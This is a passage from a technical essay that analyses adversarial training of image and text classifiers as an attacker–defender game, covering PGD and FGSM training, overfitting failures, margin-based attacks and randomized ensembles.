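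The conjectures don't form an equilibrium either. Suppose that the defender has just changed the weight from 3 to −1, because the last attack moved the average to −0.01. The attacker's conjecture is still 3. An attacker who knew that the defender expected an average of −0.01, and that the defender was rational, would have predicted −1. The attacker's calculation takes in the defender's weights but not the defender's conjecture, so the missing condition is knowledge of what the other side expects. (Aumann and Brandenburger assume finite sets of actions, while weights vary continuously. That matters little here, because each conjecture puts all its probability on a single action.)

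Economists have long modeled such players. In the Cournot model, as Nyarko and Schotter describe it, a player expects the opponent to repeat their last action. *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (Dindoš and Mezzetti, 2006) mentions the standard criticism that such a player acts "as if her opponents never changed their actions", despite repeated evidence that they do.

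Noticing the pattern would not help the linear defender, however. Suppose it saw that the average alternates between −0.01 and 0.03, and trained for 0.03 when that was due. It would choose a weight of 3, and the attacker, seeing that weight, would move the average to −0.01. The defender can't predict the next attack from past ones, because the next attack depends on the weights the defender is about to choose.

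### Putting the response rule into the loss

What the defender needs is the attacker's response rule. The worst-case formula supplies it, and substituting the formula into the loss gives

E[max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

With the attacker's choice gone, the defender has an ordinary minimization problem. Balcan and colleagues call this method *optimal adversarial training*. In the one-feature example, a weight of w can reduce the loss by at most 0.01|w| through the feature's signal, while the attack adds 0.02|w|, so any nonzero weight increases the loss. Balcan and colleagues prove that the same holds for every non-robust feature in the general game.

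The defender now moves first and knows how the attacker will reply. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) notes that a game of this kind has a solution if the strategy sets are closed and bounded and the payoff is continuous, and that this solution is also a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. In the linear game, the defender's best classifier is the same as in the simultaneous game's equilibrium, because moving first does not hurt the defender when a pure equilibrium exists and the regularization ensures that only one set of weights is best.

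Each side is right about the other, because the defender's conjecture is true for all the weights it considers, including those it rejects, and the attacker sees the finished weights. Neither has to know what the other expects. But the defender relies on the attacker having the assumed budget and objective. For example, a feature with an average of 0.03 is robust against a budget of 0.02, but an outside attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reverse it.

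### What happened in the experiments

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features, each with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attack budget was 0.02. They trained each classifier for 50 rounds and counted a test example as robustly correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under every attack within the budget. A linear model makes it possible to calculate this exactly.

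| Training method | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | 100% | 0% |
| Response rule built in | 70% | 70% |

The 70% is the reliability of the robust feature, so the second classifier behaves much as it would at equilibrium. It gives up 30 percentage points of clean accuracy. This doesn't affect its payoff, because the game counts only attacked examples, but a developer might well care about the loss.

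The hand calculation also suggests how alternating training could produce 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Suppose half of the non-robust features are at each stage of the cycle, so that 1,000 have weight 3a and 1,000 have weight −a, where a is positive. If we ignore the robust feature, the correct label's average score on clean data is 1,000 × 0.01 × (3a − a) = 20a. The noise has a standard deviation of only a, so the classifier is almost always right. A new worst-case attack subtracts 0.02 × 4,000a = 80a, which leaves −60a, so the classifier is almost always wrong. The weights that Balcan and colleagues measured after 50 rounds are consistent with this explanation, since the positive weights were larger than the negative ones.

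Their theorem does not cover this experiment. The simplified theorem requires a budget of more than twice the average, and here it is exactly twice. With this budget and λ = 0.01, even the general condition would require p to be negative. The experiment is therefore evidence that the problem extends beyond the cases in the proof.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. With a budget of 64/255 of the full brightness range, the classifier with the response rule built in had a robust accuracy of about 80% after ten rounds, compared with 20% for alternating training. With a budget of 96/255, the figures were around 50% and 0%, and at 128/255 both methods scored zero.

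In alternating training on MNIST, the change in the weights from round to round stayed around 0.3, almost three times the change with the other method. Fluctuation alone would be weak evidence of a cycle. In *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, Bagunu (2026) found that a learning attacker and detector failed to settle over twenty rounds, but retraining one side against a frozen opponent produced swings of similar size. For the linear classifier, there is also a proof that the signs must flip.

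### Why better optimization made the defender worse

In the main MNIST experiment, the defender took five gradient steps (small adjustments that reduce the loss) between attacks. Balcan and colleagues varied this number. With one step, alternating training and the other method had similar robust accuracy. With two steps, the robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10 percentage points lower than with one, and with three it was almost 20 points lower. The other method improved slightly as the number of steps increased.

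More steps bring the defender closer to an exact best response, so it becomes more rational in the theorem's sense. But it optimizes against the last attack, and the better it fits that attack, the further it moves from the weights the attack was chosen for.

Balcan and colleagues found it surprising that one step was enough to make the methods similar, but the gradients show why. When no weight is zero, a tiny change in the weights doesn't change any of their signs, so the worst-case attack stays the same. The gradient of the loss with the attack held fixed therefore equals the gradient with the response rule built in at those weights. The methods differ only when the defender keeps updating the weights without recalculating the attack.

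The one-feature example behaves the same way. If the defender moves the weight by only a tenth of the gradient before each new attack, the weight drifts to zero and then stays within about 0.003 of it. Complete best responses make it alternate between −1 and 3. Adversarial training that recalculates the attack before every small update is therefore less exposed to this problem than training that alternates complete best responses.

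### Response rules without a formula

A neural network has no simple formula for its worst-case attack. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang et al., 2021) approximates the attacker's response rule for language models. The attacker adjusts the numerical representation of a text in a few gradient steps. Each step is a known calculation, so the defender can compute how the final attack would change if the model's parameters changed, and include this effect in its gradient, whereas the standard gradient omits it. The paper describes the defender as knowing the attacker's strategy "instead of only the outcome".

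On English-to-Vietnamese translation, their method scored 32.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 31.6 for the best existing method they tested. They were trying to improve accuracy on ordinary text and chose weak attacks, so the result shows that one can train with an approximate response rule but is little evidence of robustness. In the linear game, their extra term would be zero except where a weight changes sign, and the defender benefits from recalculating the attack as its own weights change.

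*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) cautions that theoretical work on the equilibria of adversarial training covers only toy models, such as linear classifiers. It attributes the failure in the linear game to the defender mistakenly fitting non-robust features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion under different assumptions. It proves that when the data has a particular structure, adversarial training leads a network to learn the robust features, while standard training leads it to learn the non-robust ones.

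## Image networks trained against gradient attacks

Developers use gradients to search for attacks on deep image networks, and Mądry and colleagues made training against such a search the standard form of adversarial training. Their defender takes only one small training step before each new search, so it is less prone to the cycling seen with the linear classifier. Two of the Aumann–Brandenburger conditions still look doubtful, because the training attacker may be too weak an optimizer to count as rational and its payoff differs from that of an attacker who only wants a wrong label.

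### The objective and the attack

Mądry and colleagues' objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image with the correct label y, and δ is the attacker's change to the pixels. S is the set of allowed changes, usually all those that move no pixel value by more than a budget ε. L is the loss, typically the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The maximum is the loss under the most damaging allowed change to one image, E averages over images, and the defender looks for the weights that minimize this average. Since the maximum is inside the average, the attacker chooses a separate change for each image, after seeing the image and the weights.

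The attack is called *projected gradient descent* (PGD), although it climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
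5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The defender then updates its weights on the changed images, and the attack starts again on the next batch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Mądry's team used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues' original attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the unchanged image.

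Each attack step requires its own gradient calculation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimate that training against an N-step attack takes roughly N times as much computation as ordinary training. This gives developers a strong incentive to train against attacks with few steps.

### A gradient that includes the attacker's reply

In the linear game, an update that held the attack fixed could still allow for the attacker's reply. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, gives the general reason. Let φ(θ) be the loss on an image after the attacker has made its best reply to θ. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single attack δ* is best, then

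∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where both gradients are with respect to θ. The left side takes the attacker's reply into account, and the right side ignores it. They are equal because an attacker who is already at the best attack gains almost nothing by adjusting it after a tiny change in the weights. A defender that finds the best attack before every small step is therefore training against the attacker's response rule, without ever writing the rule down.

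Deep networks break the theorem's assumptions. Many of their units output zero for any negative input, which puts kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only a local maximum, and they reply that the update still reduces the loss against the attack it found. This is a much weaker claim than reducing the worst-case loss, because a more damaging attack may exist elsewhere within the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the wrong attack yields a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies instead on the method working well in practice.

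When several attacks tie for best, a step of any size against the gradient at one of them can increase the loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. It disproved the claim, which Mądry and colleagues had derived from the theorem, that a step against the gradient at *any* best attack reduces φ.

This can happen in a network with just two weights, u and v. Suppose attack A causes a loss of 1 + u and attack B causes a loss of 1 − u + v. At u = v = 0, both losses are 1. A defender that trains on A lowers u by t. The loss from A falls to 1 − t, but the loss from B rises to 1 + t, so the attacker switches to B and the defender is worse off. Lowering u by t and v by 2t would have reduced both losses to 1 − t.

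Latorre's team proposed a method that looks for such directions. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as finding the best weighted combination of the gradients at several attacks. In the two-weight example, weighting A's gradient by 0.6 and B's by 0.4 produces the direction that reduces both losses. On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness faster than PGD training early in training. But PGD training gave better results on networks with the usual components, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem therefore makes it plausible that the defender is learning the right response rule, but does not prove it for real networks.

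### Is the training attacker rational?

A rational attacker finds the change that maximizes the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method to solve it every time. The best evidence that PGD comes close is an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The changes it found were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Even so, a longer attack did more damage than the seven-step one they used in training. One of their networks classified 50.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version.

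FGSM is much further from rational. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Attack used in training | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Mądry's team attribute this to FGSM producing such a restricted set of changes that the network can learn to recognize them.

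This failure, which Wong and colleagues named *catastrophic overfitting*, happens suddenly. In a CIFAR-10 training run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss from PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss from FGSM, so the FGSM attacker had been nearly rational. After that it no longer was, although its procedure hadn't changed.

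The network had changed. FGSM is guaranteed to find the best attack if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. To check whether it was, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby, scoring 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average score fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse, so a single long step along the first gradient no longer produced a strong attack. The score also fell in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise, and setting it to zero brought the score back up from 0.08 to 0.71.

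At this point, the defender's conjecture about the training attacker is right, and the network handles most of the single-step attacks it has adapted to. Against an attacker that actually maximizes the loss, the same conjecture is wrong on practically every image the network would otherwise classify correctly. A developer who monitored only accuracy against the training attack would see a large improvement, much as the linear classifier's training loss was lowest just before its worst result.

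### Cheap attackers that work, up to a point

Wong and colleagues found a simple fix for FGSM training. Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46%. They concluded that "Defenders don't need strong adversaries during training". Their own results are a little less favorable, because seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached almost 51%, although it took over an hour instead of 12 minutes. When they lengthened the FGSM step to twice the budget, accuracy fell back to zero.

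Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start only raises the budget at which FGSM training fails. Plain FGSM training worked for budgets up to 6/255 of the pixel range, and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy was zero again. They also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that random starts help by exposing the network to a wider variety of attacks. When they trained a network on PGD attacks forced to the extreme corners of the budget, as FGSM's are, it was just as robust as with ordinary PGD. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the average change to the image smaller, and the gradient is more reliable over short distances. Shortening the FGSM step, with no randomness, worked equally well.

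GradAlign adds a penalty to the defender's loss that keeps the gradients around each image pointing the same way. It prevented catastrophic overfitting at every attack budget tested, using about three times the compute of FGSM training. This fix is unusual in terms of the game because it leaves the attacker unchanged and restricts the defender to networks on which a weak attacker is nearly rational. Research on fast training continues, and *SORA* (2026) describes both the random start and GradAlign and presents its own variant.

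### An attacker rewarded for the wrong thing

Even a perfectly rational training attacker would have the cross-entropy as its payoff, while most outside attackers only care whether the network gives the wrong label. Developers use the cross-entropy because the error is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that substituting a loss for the error is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. The loss is an upper bound on the error, so the defender limits the error by minimizing the loss, but the attacker may not raise the error at all by maximizing it.

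In their counterexample, the attacker can make a network with K classes produce either of two outputs. With ten classes, and a small constant in their formula set to 0.01, the first output gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The network's answer is therefore correct, even though the probabilities are nearly equal. The second output gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, so the answer is wrong. The cross-entropy is about 2.21 for the first output and 0.71 for the second. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy therefore chooses the first output and fails, although the second would have succeeded.

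They also give an example of a small classifier where this happens. Its input is a point (x₁, x₂), and its scores for the three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input starts at (0, −1), the correct class is the first, and the attacker can move the input up to 0.8 in any direction.

| Attacker maximizes | New input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
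| Lead of a wrong class | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The cross-entropy attacker lowers the correct class's score as far as it can. This brings the score closer to those of both wrong classes, but neither overtakes it. The other attacker targets a single wrong class, to make it score higher than the correct one.

Robey and colleagues go a bit far in concluding that the substitute loss "voids all guarantees" of robustness. If the worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct label has a probability above one half under every allowed attack, so none of them can succeed. This is the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues had in mind. But it requires the loss to be this low under the true worst-case attack, and a network that misclassifies half of all attacked images is far from meeting that condition. The objection therefore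 still holds at the losses real networks reach.

### Giving the attacker its own payoff

Robey's team gives the players different objectives. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the attacked images. The attacker maximizes the *margin*, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, over all wrong classes and all allowed changes. The team proves that if the largest margin is positive, the change that achieves it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed change does. The margin varies continuously, so the attacker can use gradients to search for errors directly.

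The resulting attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. The game is no longer zero-sum, but Theorem A doesn't require it to be. The proof for BETA assumes that the attacker finds the largest margin. Gradient search can't guarantee that in a deep network, so the attacker's rationality remains in doubt even though BETA corrects its payoff.

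Against a PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10, PGD with 40 steps left an accuracy of 45.9%, and BETA with ten steps left 43.6%. This suggests that an attack using the wrong payoff fails on around two more images in a hundred, though part of the difference may be due to BETA's extra computation, since it runs nine searches of ten steps each and PGD runs one search of 40. On nine of the most robust published networks, BETA's results were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, and BETA ran about five times faster.

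Robey and colleagues also trained networks against BETA. The table gives accuracies for the checkpoint (saved version of the network) that did best on held-out images and for the last checkpoint. APGD is a stronger variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack used in training | Under 10-step PGD: best | Last | Under APGD: best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
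| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps each, the best checkpoints are about equally robust. Correcting the payoff therefore didn't produce a better network, but the network it produced did not deteriorate as training went on. Small differences in this table may be unreliable, because the last PGD-trained checkpoint did better under APGD than under ordinary PGD, even though APGD is expected to be the stronger attack.

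### Robust overfitting

The decline in the PGD row is an example of *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. They also found that stopping PGD training early matched the gains of almost every later refinement of the method.

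Robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, can't result from a weak attack, because the network becomes less robust to the same attack it trains on. Andriushchenko and Flammarion distinguish the two, partly because GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting but did not stop a slight decline in robustness during longer training.

The cause of the decline is still disputed. Robey and colleagues attribute it to the substitute loss because the decline nearly disappears under BETA. But *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that adding 500,000 extra model-labeled images to CIFAR-10 eliminates it. That remedy works without replacing the substitute loss with the margin as the attacker's payoff, so the substitute loss cannot be the only cause. Too little data seems at least as good an explanation.

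The data explanation also suggests a difference between the payoffs in training and those against an outside attacker that no choice of loss would remove. Training payoffs are averages over a fixed set of images, while an outside attacker can use images the defender has never seen. Both players can therefore know the training payoffs perfectly and still be playing a slightly different game from the one against outside attackers, which is the one that matters for the defender.

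### What each side knows

Researchers usually give the attacker all the network's weights, which makes attacks much more effective. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy against seven-step attacks built on the network itself, compared with 64.2% against those built on an independently trained copy.

The defender learns about the training attacker only through its attacks, but the developer wrote the attack procedure and set its budget, so nothing about that attacker is secret. The defender has only the developer's assumptions about outside attackers. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits held up well against changes to the images as large as those in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded that size.

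As in the linear game, neither side represents what the other *expects*, so Theorem A doesn't apply. This form of training is closer to Aumann and Brandenburger's Preliminary Observation, in which each player is right about what the other does. The attacker is right about the weights, and the defender is approximately right about the response rule as long as the attacker's search is good, its payoff is close to the true one, and outside attackers stay within the budget. The defender is also only approximately rational, because gradient training finds good weights but doesn't guarantee the best ones. Small networks can fail outright, and some that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

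Even when all this goes well, the defender gains only modest robustness. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust networks charted for CIFAR-10 classify between 27% and 64% of images correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The best network that Robey and colleagues tested, published in 2023, reached 70.7%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a deeper network of the same family at the top of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. On ImageNet, with half the budget, the range in *VanillaBench* is 26% to 64%, compared with 30% for the fast-trained network of Wong and colleagues in 2020. On CIFAR-10, robust networks were also 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than conventionally trained networks of the same design.

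All these figures are for a single network whose weights the attacker can study before attacking. A defender that chose at random among several networks would at least keep the attacker from knowing which one it faces.

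## Classifiers that choose at random

The two-attack game has no equilibrium in which both players make definite choices. Games with real classifiers can also lack one, depending on the penalty for attacking and which classifiers the defender can choose from.

### An attacker who pays for every change

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) studies classifiers with two labels, positive and negative. An attacker can move each input by a distance of up to ε. The attacker's payoff is the classifier's error rate minus a penalty proportional to either the share of inputs moved or the average distance they are moved. The penalty represents limited computing power or the risk of detection.

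This attacker moves an input only if doing so turns a right answer into a wrong one. Pinot and colleagues prove that their game has no pure equilibrium, provided that examples of both labels can occur anywhere among the inputs. The argument concerns a thin strip on the positive side of the classifier's decision boundary:

1. The best attack pushes every positive example in the strip across the boundary, where the classifier gets it wrong.
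2. The classifier already gets the negative examples in the strip wrong, so the attacker leaves them there.
3. After the attack, the strip contains only negative examples, and the defender would do better to label it negative.

No classifier is a best response to the best attack on it. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "will never achieve a perfect defense". That may be true, but it is little help in judging whether the training is worthwhile. Even without an equilibrium, some classifier may have the lowest worst-case error, and a defender who moves first can look for it.

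### Why the linear game is different

The linear game of Balcan and colleagues does have a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts features that the classifier doesn't use. The attacker faces no penalty for these shifts. If there were any penalty, the attacker would not shift an unused feature, and the defender would then do better by using it.

Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that their game can have a pure equilibrium if attacks are not penalized. In their example, the inputs for each label follow a bell curve on a line. The attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, even those it cannot get across, and this leaves the boundary in the best place. They call this equilibrium trivial, but Pydi and Jog (2022) prove in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that a pure equilibrium always exists when there are two labels, attacks are not penalized, and the defender can assign the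 labels to any regions of the input space.

It also matters that the linear game uses the hinge loss instead of counting errors. Suppose the attacker in the one-feature example incurs a penalty of c per unit of shift, with c between 0 and 1. The game still has an equilibrium, but it moves to a defender's weight of c and an attacker's shift of 0.01(1 − c). These are best responses to each other because, at that weight, the attacker's gain from shifting exactly equals the penalty, and the shift leaves an average of 0.01c, for which the best weight is c.

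Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that max-min equals min-max even without randomization if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex. They add that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error count under attack, so the result doesn't help much with real classifiers.

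### Two classifiers with different weaknesses

Meunier and colleagues also give a small example in which randomization helps. Half of the inputs are at 0 on a line and are labeled negative. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these are labeled positive. The attacker can move each input by up to 1 without penalty. Classifier L labels an input positive only if it is to the left of −1/2, and classifier R only if it is to the right of 1/2.

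The attacker moves all the positive inputs to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. It then has to decide what to do with the negative inputs. The table gives the overall error rate.

| | Negative inputs moved to −1 | Negative inputs moved to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier L | 1 | 1/2 |
| Classifier R | 1/2 | 1 |

This game is the two-attack game with every payoff halved and then increased by 1/2. An attacker who sees a fixed classifier can make it misclassify every input. If the defender instead picks L or R with equal probability for each input, the error rate is 3/4 whichever way the attacker moves the negative inputs.

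In equilibrium, the attacker must also randomize. If it always moved the negative inputs to 1, the defender could use L every time and cut the error rate to 1/2. If it moves each negative input left or right with equal probability, both classifiers have an error rate of 3/4, and neither side can gain by changing. The attacker's randomizing serves only to make the defender's mixture a best response. It does no extra damage, since some deterministic attack does just as well against any given mixture.

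### When an equilibrium exists

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games with finitely many actions. Meunier and colleagues extend its conclusion to the adversarial examples game, where classifiers and attacks can both vary continuously. They show that max-min equals min-max if both players can randomize and the loss is bounded and satisfies a mild continuity condition. Optimization researchers call this equality a *zero duality gap*.

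The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to get as close to one as it likes. The game then has approximate equilibria, in which the defender could gain only an arbitrarily small amount. Meunier and colleagues give two conditions under which an exact equilibrium exists:

- The defender chooses among finitely many classifiers.
- The set of possible parameters is compact (for a list of numbers, closed and bounded), and the loss is lower semi-continuous in them, meaning that it is never suddenly higher at one setting than at all the settings around it.

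The error count can fail the continuity requirement. An input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error, but a tiny change in the weights may be enough to correct it. A developer who chooses at random among a few trained networks meets the first condition, but the quality of the equilibrium is then limited by the quality of those networks.

### Training a mixture

Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for mixing a fixed list of classifiers. It repeatedly finds a nearly optimal attack on the current mixture and moves probability towards the classifiers that do best under that attack. It provably approaches the best mixture, apart from an error due to imperfect attacks. They have no such guarantee for their neural network method, which also trains the networks themselves. On CIFAR-10, that method improved accuracy under attack by just over one percentage point compared with ordinary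 adversarial training, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed "fully randomized adversarial training" (FRAT) in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*. FRAT updates the networks and their probabilities together, giving more weight to networks with lower losses. The attacker follows the gradient as in PGD but adds random noise at each step, so its attacks are random too. Xie and colleagues prove that an idealized, continuous-time version converges to a mixed equilibrium. The attacker in the proof responds to the average of all the defender's past mixtures, whereas in the image experiments it responded only to the latest one.

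The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. An attack counts as successful if either of two strong variants of PGD works.

| Training method | Networks | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1 | 80.6% | 47.6% |
| Pinot and colleagues | 2 | 80.6% | 45.0% |
| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6% | 49.4% |

FRAT's gain of 1.8 points required more than four times as much computation per training step. Meunier and colleagues had reported a one-point gain for their method, but it did not replicate.

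### An attack on the average

The result for Pinot and colleagues' method is surprising because they originally reported a large gain. They train one network adversarially, train a second on attacks against the first, and choose between them at random. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack was at fault. It was given the exact probabilities and followed the gradient of the average loss. Suppose the attacker can move a distance of 1, and a move of 0.8 to the right fools one network while a move of 0.8 upwards fools the other. Either move would succeed half the time. But the average gradient may point diagonally, and a diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards,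 so it fools neither network.

Their attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time and adjusts the change to the input to fool each one, unless the adjustment would make the mixture more accurate overall. A mixture trained by Pinot and colleagues' method was 61.1% accurate under the averaged attack and 40.7% accurate under ARC, compared with 45.7% for the first network alone. The best way to mix the two networks was always to use only the first.

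In the theorem's terms, the averaged attacker knew the payoffs and the defender's probabilities but was not rational. Xie and colleagues' comparison does not include ARC, so FRAT's advantage may also be smaller than it appears.

### Could a fixed classifier do as well?

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when mixing classifiers helps. For each input, they take the probability that a randomly drawn classifier can be fooled by some allowed change, and subtract the highest probability that any *single* change fools the drawn classifier. They call the difference the *matching penny gap*, after a children's game with the same structure as the two-attack game. Under attack, a mixture's error rate is its members' average error rate minus the average gap.

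In the example with L and R, each classifier has an error rate of 1. On a negative input, one change fools L and another fools R, but no single change fools both, so the gap is 1/2. The gap is zero on positive inputs, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's error rate is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

For real networks the gap can be small. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested an equal mixture of three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on attacks aimed at the others, so an attack aimed at one network should have left the mixture about 58% accurate. The ARC attack reduced it to 14.9%, so on most images a single change must have fooled all three networks.

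Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that, for any mixture of two-label classifiers, some fixed classifier is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture labels input x positive. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 defines a fixed classifier that labels x positive when h(x) is greater than t. The mixture's error rate under attack is at least the average of these classifiers' error rates, so the best of them does at least as well as the mixture.

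With L and R, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that answers "positive" on both sides and is always wrong under attack. Thresholds of 1/2 or more give one that always answers "negative" and is wrong half the time. The average error rate is 3/4, the same as for the mixture. The second classifier therefore makes fewer errors under attack than the mixture, although a classifier that always gives the same answer is hardly useful.

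The theorem helps only if the defender can use the better classifier. For a mixture of networks, that classifier is a weighted vote, which requires running every network on every input, whereas choosing one at random requires running only that one. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives this reduction in computation as a reason to keep working on mixtures, and proposes a method for training them.

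### Three labels

The theorem does not extend to three or more labels. A counterexample has three equally common inputs with different labels, placed at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2ε. The attacker can move any two inputs to their midpoint but cannot move all three to the same point.

A fixed classifier gives one label at each midpoint. To protect an input, it must give that input's label at both neighboring midpoints, which leaves the other two inputs open to attack. Its error rate is therefore at least 2/3. A classifier that picks each of the two possible labels with probability 1/2 at each midpoint has an error rate of 1/2.

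*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several datasets on which randomizing significantly reduces the lowest achievable error rate. It also identifies three structural conditions that data must meet for randomization to help. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so the theorem for two labels doesn't rule out a benefit there. The gains measured so far suggest that the benefit is small, or that nobody has yet found a good way to train for it.

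### Knowing the mixture but not the draw

These results assume an attacker who knows every network and its probability, but not which network the defender will draw. The attacker's conjecture then equals the defender's true probabilities. For actual play to be an equilibrium, the defender must also be right about the attacker's probabilities, which is harder to arrange. A defender that trains against one definite attack per image has no reason to randomize, just as the defender with L and R would settle on L if the negative inputs always moved to 1. FRAT comes closer to meeting this condition because its training attacker randomizes.

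In Theorem A, a mixture can also represent just the attacker's uncertainty, as when a developer secretly picks one of two models and uses it permanently. In the two-attack game, this differs from drawing a new model for every request only after the first attack. If the choice is permanent and that attack fails, the attacker knows which model it faces and succeeds with the other attack. When each request gets a new draw, the attacker learns nothing about the next model from a failure, and the conjectures are still in equilibrium.

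But the attacker can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a classifier answers an attacked input correctly with probability p, it survives N independent attempts with probability p^N. At p = 1/2, an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time. The equilibrium value describes a single attempt, or the average over many, so it doesn't apply to the different game played by an attacker who needs only one success and can retry without penalty.

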